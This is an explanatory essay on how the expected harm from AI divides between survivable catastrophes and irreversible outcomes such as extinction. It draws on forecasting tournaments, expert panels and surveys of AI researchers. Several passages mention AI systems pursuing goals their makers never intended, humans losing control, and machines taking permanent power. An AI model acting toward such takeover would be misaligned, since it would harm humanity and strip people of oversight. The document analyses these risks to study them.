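# How expected harm from AI divides between survivable disasters and irreversible ones

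## What separates a survivable AI disaster from an irreversible one, and what is expected harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do harm because people misuse them, because the systems pursue goals their makers never intended, or because heavy reliance on them gradually weakens the institutions people live under. The harm could range from a single car crash to human extinction. Philosophers have studied the most severe harms under the name "existential risk" since Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry. More recently, forecasters have begun to estimate the probability of harm at several levels of severity.

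Recoverability separates survivable AI disasters from irreversible ones. A survivable disaster does great harm but leaves humanity able to recover and correct its course. People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about which disasters matter most. Suppose two people both see a 4% chance this century of an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, including a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. One of them counts the deaths in each case and worries about both. The other thinks extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so the remaining 3% hardly matters by comparison. They would spend a safety budget differently. Real people disagree about the probabilities too. SCAI, a Singapore government conference on AI, lists severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability as matters on which opinions about AI harms vary.

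### A ladder of severity

The least severe harms are single incidents, such as self-driving car crashes, biased hiring software and leaks of private data. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites over 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public register of incidents in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

The next level up is a major harm event, a single AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. This threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Above that are events with more than a million deaths, the threshold for catastrophic loss of life in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on expert judgements.

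The Forecasting Research Institute defines an AI catastrophe as an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. With a world population of roughly eight billion, that means more than 800 million deaths. Collapse, in which people survive but advanced civilisation does not, is worse, and extinction is worse still. For a 2022 forecasting tournament, the institute defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

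The thresholds are unevenly spaced. Going from 50 deaths to a million is a factor of 20,000, from a million to 800 million a factor of 800, and from 800 million to everyone a factor of only ten. Most of the philosophical argument concerns that last step, and nothing in living memory is much of a guide to it. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, on the range that Grey and Segerie give. That was roughly 3% to 6% of the people then alive, which is still below the 10% line.

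Researchers define "catastrophic" differently. Grey and Segerie apply it to risks that affect about 10% of the world's people but still allow recovery, which excludes extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it by the number of deaths and includes extinction. In the MIT study, experts used a five-level scale from MIT FutureTech, whose top level covers both "more than a million deaths" and an existential threat to humanity. The scale also sets thresholds for money, infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms, and the researchers told the experts to use whichever type of harm gave the highest level. A $100 billion financial loss with no deaths is therefore on the same level as extinction, while an accident that kills 50 people is on level three. The Forecasting Research Institute counts both the financial loss and the accident as major harm events. A percentage for "catastrophic"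 AI harm means very little unless the reader knows which definition it uses, and the MIT percentages cannot show how harm divides between disasters people survive and disasters they don't.

### Death toll and permanence are separate matters

On a scale that ranks disasters by deaths, the top level is extinction, which is irreversible. Below that level, the number of deaths does not determine whether a disaster is irreversible.

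The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, far above the 10% line if Europe is treated as the whole population, and Europe recovered. There is no historical case of the opposite, an irreversible disaster with a death toll below that line, so philosophers have to invent one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of powerful AI. Life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and keep hoping to win, but only the regime's inner circle knows that the technology has made it impossible to remove. The scenario requires no mass death, but it is a case of permanent disempowerment, a lasting and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. It belongs with extinction in the irreversible tail, the outcomes at the far end of the harm distribution that nobody can undo.

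The distinction matters because people can learn from a survivable failure. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey, for example, expected smaller "warning events" to bring protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. An irreversible failure allows no second attempt, which is why Grey and Segerie say such risks call for prevention rather than reaction.

### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

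The usual names for the two kinds of danger are global catastrophic risk and existential risk. A global catastrophic risk threatens very serious harm worldwide. An existential risk is the extreme case, which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

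Bostrom sorts risks by scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk, from one person to nearly all future generations. Severity is how badly the harm affects that population, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A risk is existential only if it is crushing and affects almost all future generations. A worldwide tyranny is therefore existential if it is permanent but not if it is brief, even though the people living under it would experience the first decade the same way in both cases.

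Neither scale uses a death toll, because Bostrom thinks the main loss in an existential catastrophe is everything that would have come afterwards. The two world wars and the 1918 pandemic scarcely show on a graph of world population. An existential catastrophe might show as a sharp drop, but Bostrom considers the lost future a greater loss than the drop itself. Extinction is therefore only one of his four classes. Humanity might also stagnate for ever at a low level of technology, reach a high level in a hopelessly flawed form, or ruin good prospects later on. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) has a simpler list: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world with civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form.

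Greaves finds several difficulties with defining an irreversible disaster simply as human extinction. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify "premature" extinction. Extinction also need not be a disaster if equally intelligent and sentient successors replace *Homo sapiens*. And the definition leaves out permanent dictatorship and a collapse from which civilization never recovers, which people who study these risks fear about as much.

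But "potential" is itself hard to define. Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. She imagines a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. If "potential" meant the best future still possible, humanity would have lost nothing, which is absurd, but most of the future's expected value would be gone. She suggests 90% as the cut-off and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. A huge but brief episode of suffering could meet that test, so she adds that one might also require the loss to be permanent.

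Defining "irreversible" as "with very little chance of recovery" makes such disasters harder to forecast, because there is no sharp line between little chance and very little. People living through the event can't always tell which side of the line they are on either, as the secret dictatorship shows. Extinction avoids both problems, which largely explains why researchers so often measure it instead. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, limit themselves to extinction for nearly the same reason, because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. But extinction forecasts leave out other irreversible disasters.

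*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, rejects Bostrom's classification because it puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category and can never count genocide as an existential risk. This is a fair description of the scheme. But Bostrom ranks existential risks as more serious than any others only for a fixed probability, and he assumes that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live. When probabilities differ, the ranking no longer follows from the categories. A likely atrocity can outweigh an unlikely extinction, depending on the numbers and on the value one gives to people not yet born. Comparing the two requires a measure that combines size with probability.

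### Expected harm

Expected harm is that measure. Take each possible outcome, multiply its harm by its probability, and add up the results. If the harm is deaths, the sum is the expected deaths:

$$E[D] = \sum_i p_i \, d_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $d_i$ the number of people it kills. The table below applies this to invented numbers. Each row gives the chance that the worst AI event of the century falls within a certain band, and the missing 41% is the chance that no AI event kills as many as 50 people.

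| Deaths in the worst AI event | Chance of this band | Chance of this band or worse | Assumed average deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 million | 50% | 59% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 million to 800 million | 5% | 9% | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Over 800 million, with survivors | 3% | 4% | 2 billion | 60 million |
| Extinction | 1% | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |

The third column gives exceedance probabilities, the chance that harm is *at least* a given size, so the values can only fall down the table. Forecasting questions nearly always use this form ("more than 10% of people die"). Subtracting the probability in the row below from a row's own probability gives the chance that harm falls within that row's band.

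Expected deaths total about 140 million. Extinction, in the bottom row, has a probability of only 1% but accounts for 80 million of them, or 57%. The most likely kind of disaster, in the top row, contributes 500. The 80 million is a weight for comparing dangers, not a prediction, since either extinction happens and eight billion people die, or it doesn't and nobody dies of it. The weight also depends on whose probabilities are used. Bostrom means the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence, which is hard to determine in practice.

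One more quantity is useful. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another happens. The conditional extinction probability is the chance that an AI catastrophe, if there is one, ends in extinction:

$$P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{catastrophe}) = \frac{P(\text{extinction})}{P(\text{catastrophe})} = \frac{1\%}{4\%} = 25\%$$

How expected deaths divide depends on this ratio, $c$. Given a catastrophe, extinction contributes $8c$ billion expected deaths and the survivable cases contribute $2(1-c)$ billion. The two are equal when $c$ is 20%, and extinction accounts for most of the expected deaths when $c$ is higher. A forecaster who kept the 4% chance of catastrophe but thought only one catastrophe in ten would kill everyone would get 32 million expected deaths from extinction and 72 million from the rest.

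The 2 billion figure is somewhat doubtful. A catastrophe with survivors might kill anywhere from 800 million people to nearly 8 billion, and answers to a threshold question don't show where in that range the average lies. If the average were 4 billion, expected deaths in the survivable row would double to 120 million and exceed those from extinction, even with every probability unchanged.

These figures count only the people the event kills. The person in the opening example who cares about later generations would replace the 8 billion in the last row with a far larger number, making the other rows negligible by comparison. Her opponent can accept every percentage in the table and still keep the 8 billion.

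### Why the survivable part is a difference

Anyone who takes these ideas to real forecasts has to remember that the categories are nested. An event that kills everyone also kills more than a tenth of everyone, so a forecast for AI catastrophe already contains the forecast for AI extinction. (A population that dwindled over a century could in principle reach 5,000 without ever losing 10% in five years, but that is a curiosity.) Adding the two forecasts would count extinction twice. To find the chance of a catastrophe with survivors one subtracts:

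$$P(\text{catastrophe with survivors}) = P(\text{catastrophe}) - P(\text{extinction})$$

In the table this is 4% minus 1%. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave median probabilities of 2.13% for AI catastrophe and 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100, a difference of 1.75 percentage points. This difference is a usable approximation, but it may not match any forecaster's own estimate, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

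The subtraction also removes only extinction, so the 1.75% still includes collapses from which the survivors never rebuild. It is better read as an upper limit on the chance of a survivable catastrophe. Neither forecast covers a bloodless permanent dictatorship. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey has a separate question about whether large democracies will slide into authoritarianism, but the change need not be permanent. Hadshar, comparing the tournament's extinction figures with Ord's estimates, notes that Ord's category, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, includes more than extinction, so some gap between the figures would remain even if the forecasters and Ord agreed about everything.

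## How likely do forecasting tournaments think AI catastrophe and AI extinction are?

The 2022 tournament that produced the 2.13% and 0.38% medians is still the clearest source on how AI risk splits between catastrophe and extinction, because the same groups answered both questions under the same rules. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, closing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields relevant to human survival. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the results table in the same post has answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers are almost certainly swapped.

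### How the tournament worked

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers planned to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction and, with money at stake, have the two groups debate until they reached good shared answers. Participants worked through four stages, revising their probabilities and written reasons in teams, and could win prizes for good written arguments.

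Accuracy is hard to reward when the question is about 2100, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for every deadline after 2030. Each forecaster gave her own probability and also predicted the probabilities that other superforecasters and experts would give. The closer those predictions were, the higher her score. Forecasters can be scored this way within months, but the score directly measures how well they understand the other participants, which may or may not go along with being right about AI.

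The table gives the median answers on catastrophe (the 10% threshold) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left). It also gives the superforecasters' figures for nuclear and biological risks.

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
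| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Biological catastrophe | Superforecasters | – | – | 1.8% |
| Biological extinction | Superforecasters | – | – | 0.012% |

The biological rows are weaker evidence than the others. The tournament's funders worried that open discussion of engineered diseases might spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about pathogens only in a single survey afterwards, with no team debate. Each biological figure is also the sum of two medians, one for natural and one for engineered pathogens.

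### AI compared with nuclear war and disease

Superforecasters saw a one-in-10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a one-in-a-million chance of AI extinction. They placed nearly all the risk later. Going by the medians, more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk for the century falls after 2050. The AI experts expected trouble sooner, and their 1.1% estimate for extinction by 2050 is about three times the superforecasters' figure for the whole century. For 2100, the experts' estimates were between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction.

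The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and thirty times as likely as disease. Their medians for all causes together were about 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, so AI accounts for a modest part of the catastrophe risk and a large part of the extinction risk.

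Despite the low probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. But superforecasters who were asked after the tournament how they would allocate $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin, even though they believed nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

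### Who the AI experts were

In reports of the tournament, "domain experts" on the AI questions means only the AI specialists, 30 for catastrophe and 29 for extinction. Their medians don't include forecasts from the biologists and nuclear specialists.

The experts were also unrepresentative of their professions. The organisers recruited them through advertisements and by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research labs. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader quotes the full report's finding that about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of superforecasters. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members rank extinction risk among the top priorities.) Another reader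 points out that 51% of experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. This is a guess, but the dropout rate alone is a reason for caution. The 12% figure is the median forecast of thirty AI specialists who volunteered for months of debate about existential risk, and AI specialists in general might well give a different number.

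### Why the two groups did not converge

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money offered for persuading others. The groups' forecasts differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the stalemate is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think than if they methodically weigh clues about a distant future. They argue that people do this more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. As support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range. The same people overestimated how much long-range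 AI risk others would report.

Some participants had more mundane explanations for the failure to converge. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details of the question. The same person described teammates as about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another participant wanted calls instead of comment threads. If they are right, some of the failure was due to how the tournament was run, and better discussion might have changed people's views more.

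In the teams' written summaries, forecasters who gave low probabilities doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, citing the poor record of earlier AI predictions. They also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because handing over control would look risky. Those who gave higher probabilities replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted, and that people would hand over control anyway because doing so would be much more efficient.

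Much of this disagreement seems to have been about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. The table shows respondents' median probabilities of extinction.

| Assumption and deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
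| AGI by 2070, by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070, by 2200 | 3% | 7% |

The AI experts' initial estimate of extinction risk is about nine times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to six when both groups assume AGI, and to a little over two when the forecast period is also extended by a century. Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered, and the later questions did not define extinction, so the exact ratios don't deserve much weight. Still, a superforecaster who gives AI extinction a 3% chance by 2200 considers it a real possibility.

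Participants who were best at predicting others' answers tended to give lower probabilities themselves. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median probabilities by 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction. The top fifth of AI experts gave medians of 3% and 0.24%, compared with 12% and 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters form a small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Hadshar notes that they may have scored well because of this familiarity rather than better judgement.

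### The 2026 panel

The institute's 2026 survey was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as a monthly survey of 339 experts. The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10 and returned to the 10% question, asking about a catastrophe on that scale that AI directly causes.

| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
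|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) confirms the experts' figures. The superforecasters' figures come from a Bloomberg report that the Greek news site Insider.gr carried.

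The two expert medians for 2100, 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, don't show that experts have become less worried, because they came from very different groups. The groups might have given different medians even if they had been surveyed at the same time. The 2022 median came from thirty AI specialists in a tournament about human survival. The newer panel draws on a much wider set of professions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed the panel on AI in science, counted 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, so economists and think-tank staff made up more than half of the experts.

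Superforecasters are a more uniform group, and their long-range medians changed little between 2022 and 2026, from 0.73% to 0.88% by 2050 and from 2.13% to 2.4% by 2100. Their figure for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though the forecasters in 2026 had less than five years until the deadline and those in 2022 had more than eight. That increase is small in absolute terms. It could reflect what has happened in AI since 2022, but it could also reflect a different set of superforecasters answering without months of team debate.

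### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel to assume particular levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The rapid-scenario estimate is also five times the slow-scenario estimate for 2050, and more than twelve times for 2030, although the slow-scenario estimate for 2030 is tiny.

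The slow scenario still assumes that AI keeps improving. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an essay about the panel's scenarios as they stood in November 2025, argues that even the slowest one describes something close to AGI, or AGI itself, by the end of 2030. The institute's phrase "capable assistant" suggests something much less advanced. If the essay is right, the 2% estimate already assumes a great deal of progress, and the difference between 2% and 10% understates how much the experts' estimates depend on what AI can do.

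Experts also disagreed about how much of the risk to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some of those who gave AI a large share thought it was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the other dangers were substantial on their own. Insider.gr lists engineered pathogens and AI-driven escalation of a nuclear conflict among the routes that forecasters mentioned, and two people could agree about how such an event would happen but attribute it to different causes. One of the less worried participants wrote that the most plausible routes to so many deaths would probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. The 2022 tournament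 had to make the same distinction between its AI, nuclear and biological questions, which becomes harder as laboratories and armies adopt AI.

The institute has since put the 10% question to AI models. On September 10, 2026, the median answer of four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two are more than double the human experts' figures. The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute updates the results regularly, and in October *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reported less than 5% for 2050, so the median had apparently dropped by more than a point within weeks. A median of four models that can change that quickly is a poor basis for estimating the risk by mid-century.

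### Is there a newer forecast of extinction?

None of the six findings in the institute's summary of the ninth wave concerns extinction. The tenth wave turned to possible benefits of AI, such as longer lives and greater wealth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The AI-model forecasts include a question about human disempowerment, which covers some irreversible outcomes, but their headline figures use the 10% threshold. For 2026, there are good medians for AI catastrophe but no matching ones for AI extinction, so it isn't possible to subtract one from the other as it is with the 2022 figures.

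Some individuals give figures for extinction itself. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that AI could kill all humans and that his own estimate of the chance was above 10% within a decade. The median expert on the panel gave a 2% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's figure is more than five times as high, even though it is for a much worse event and a much earlier deadline.

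An earlier follow-up to the tournament came closer to measuring the chance of all irreversible outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who already disagreed about AI estimated the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants, all domain experts, gave 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organisers had picked people for their disagreement, so the gap is weak evidence about experts or superforecasters in general. The project counted extinction and unrecoverable collapse, which it defined as a tiny economy or population lasting a million years. It would not have counted a world where AI systems held power permanently but people lived on in large numbers.

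Metaculus is a website where members of the public make forecasts. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes the question of whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. By November 2025, 309 people had answered, and their combined estimate was 30%. The series uses the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe and allows 25 years for the fall to reach 95%.

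A 95% loss from today's population would still leave about 400 million people, 80,000 times the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. The 30% therefore includes some collapses with many survivors, so it is an upper limit on the conditional probability of extinction. The tournament medians imply slightly lower probabilities for its much stricter threshold, about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts.

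The Metaculus estimate has also been unstable. It fell from 68% with 226 forecasters around October 2024 to 57% with 230 in December. An eleven-point drop with only four more forecasters suggests that a handful of people can shift the estimate, and the question will not resolve until 2101. The gap between AI and other dangers seems more robust. In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would go on to kill 95% of humanity, and an 8% chance that a biological one would. Even after its long decline, the AI estimate is several times as high as either.

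## Do surveys of AI researchers separate extinction from other extremely bad outcomes?

Most of the forecasts so far came from groups of thirty to a few hundred people. Many more researchers have answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. People who say that AI researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction often have this survey in mind. But AI Impacts has always asked about extinction together with other outcomes, so the answers give only an upper limit on how likely researchers think extinction is. They give no probability for an AI catastrophe that humanity survives.

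### Who takes part

For its surveys, AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the newest round.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. In 2022 the survey team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at either of two large machine-learning conferences the year before, and 17% took part. In 2023 the team added four more venues, reached about 18,500 working email addresses and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The response rate was 15%.

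AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 but published them 21 months later, in September 2026, according to Portfolio, a Hungarian news site. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake.

In the 2023 survey, everyone answered a broad question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, then one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. About half got the most general version, and about a quarter got each of the others. Because assignment was random, a large difference between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from the wording rather than from differences between the respondents.

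### What each question combines

In the broad question, respondents assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

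Extinction is only an example of the outcomes in this category. A permanent world dictatorship would presumably also belong, and so might a war that killed three billion people, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. One respondent may have reserved the category for extinction while another included all of these outcomes, and their answers would not show the difference.

The three direct questions make no assumption about high-level machine intelligence and define the outcome more narrowly. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version covers the same outcome only where the cause is humans' inability to control advanced AI, which excludes, for instance, a terrorist group that designs a virus with the help of an obedient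 AI system. The third adds a 100-year limit to the general question.

This combination matters little if the goal is to separate irreversible disasters from survivable ones. "Similarly permanent and severe" rules out temporary setbacks, and a collapse from which people never recovered would probably count as severe disempowerment, so the direct questions cover nearly all irreversible disasters. No other survey or tournament discussed so far has put such a question to nearly as many people.

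Combining extinction and permanent loss of control in one question is a serious problem for estimating deaths, though. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%. The first has in mind a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that machines take permanent control without killing anyone, while the second has in mind a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of such a takeover. With eight billion people alive, the first researcher's estimate implies 720 million expected deaths and the second's implies 80 million.

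The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet also combined the outcomes when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts whether advanced AI would cause the "downfall of humanity" before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper defined this as extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors put the probability at 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

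People who cite the survey in public debate tend to leave out disempowerment. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, on the survey's median view: "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of a future in which humans survive but lose power.

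### What the researchers answered

The table combines results from Portfolio and from Grace and colleagues. The 2023 mean for the general question comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question at Harvard.

| Year | Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "Extremely bad" | – | 5% | – | – |
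| 2022 | "Extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, general | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024 | Three direct versions together | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

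In the 2024 round, 26% of respondents gave the outcome a probability of at least 25%.

In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, even though researchers had come to expect high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner. The larger pool of conferences probably doesn't explain the fall, because respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to the rest.

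Researchers became only a little more worried between 2023 and 2024, although the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points. The median moved so much because people pick round numbers. In 2023 at least half of the respondents must have answered 5% or less, and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most 3% chose anything in between. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or more. Across all three direct versions of the question, that share rose from about 47% to 51%.

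The same effect helps explain a puzzling result from 2023. The median probability was 10% for extinction through loss of control but 5% for extinction through AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The shares giving at least 10% were only four percentage points apart, a gap that chance could explain in groups of this size.

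Expected harm also depends on whether it is calculated from the median or the mean estimate. In 2023, a minority of very high answers pulled the mean for the general question up to more than three times the median. Averaging the expected harm implied by each researcher's estimate, with equal weight for each, is equivalent to using the mean, so it gives a larger total than the median does by the same factor.

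### Why subtraction fails here

The AI Impacts survey seems to allow a subtraction like the one for the 2022 tournament. "Extremely bad" should include extinction, permanent disempowerment and anything else as bad, so subtracting the answer to the general direct question about extinction or disempowerment should leave the probability of the other outcomes.

In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% both for extremely bad outcomes and for extinction or permanent disempowerment, so subtracting the second from the first leaves zero. Grace and colleagues noticed how close the answers were and suggested that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or permanent disempowerment. But the same subtraction gives a negative number with the means, which were 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, even though the first category is broader.

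Part of the gap could be real, because the direct question includes disasters caused by AI that falls short of high-level machine intelligence and the broad question does not. But most of it probably arises because people answer differently when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes, two of them good, than when they consider one terrible outcome by itself. Either way, the gap isn't an estimate of the chance of a survivable catastrophe.

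### What the surveys say about survivable harm

A disaster that people survive seems to belong under "on balance bad". Grace and colleagues report that in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used the same five categories, 524 AI researchers gave median probabilities of 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad". These medians don't establish that the researchers thought survivable disasters were five times as likely as irreversible ones.

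The survey's five categories describe advanced AI's overall long-run effect on humanity, counting good and bad together. A survivable catastrophe could fall into any of them, so the answers don't show how likely respondents think one is. If an engineered pandemic made with the help of AI killed a billion people in the 2040s, but AI then ended most diseases and people lived well for centuries, many respondents would call that future "on balance good". A future could also be "on balance bad" without any disaster, for example if nearly everyone lost their job and a few owners of AI companies kept the proceeds.

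Grace and colleagues also describe a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers that did set a minimum severity. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This category includes both survivable disasters and extinction. The result also doesn't show how likely respondents thought such a catastrophe was, since someone who put the chance at either 1% or 50% could reasonably call it plausible.

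AI Impacts also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that in the newest round, 83% of respondents thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% thought so of authoritarian control, rising inequality, and dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Fewer thought so of powerful AI with wrongly set goals (46%) and AI that causes a catastrophe (43%).

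This list is more informative than the probability questions in one way, because respondents separately rated a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals and a gradual loss of humans' role in decisions. But the catastrophe has no minimum size, so a respondent could imagine ten thousand deaths or eight billion. The concern ratings are also ambiguous, as Grace and colleagues point out, because a scenario might deserve concern for being likely, disastrous, or both, and the answers don't distinguish these reasons. False information probably ranks first because researchers can already see it happening, and its rank doesn't mean they think deepfakes would do more damage than a rogue AI.

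### Who answers, and who doesn't

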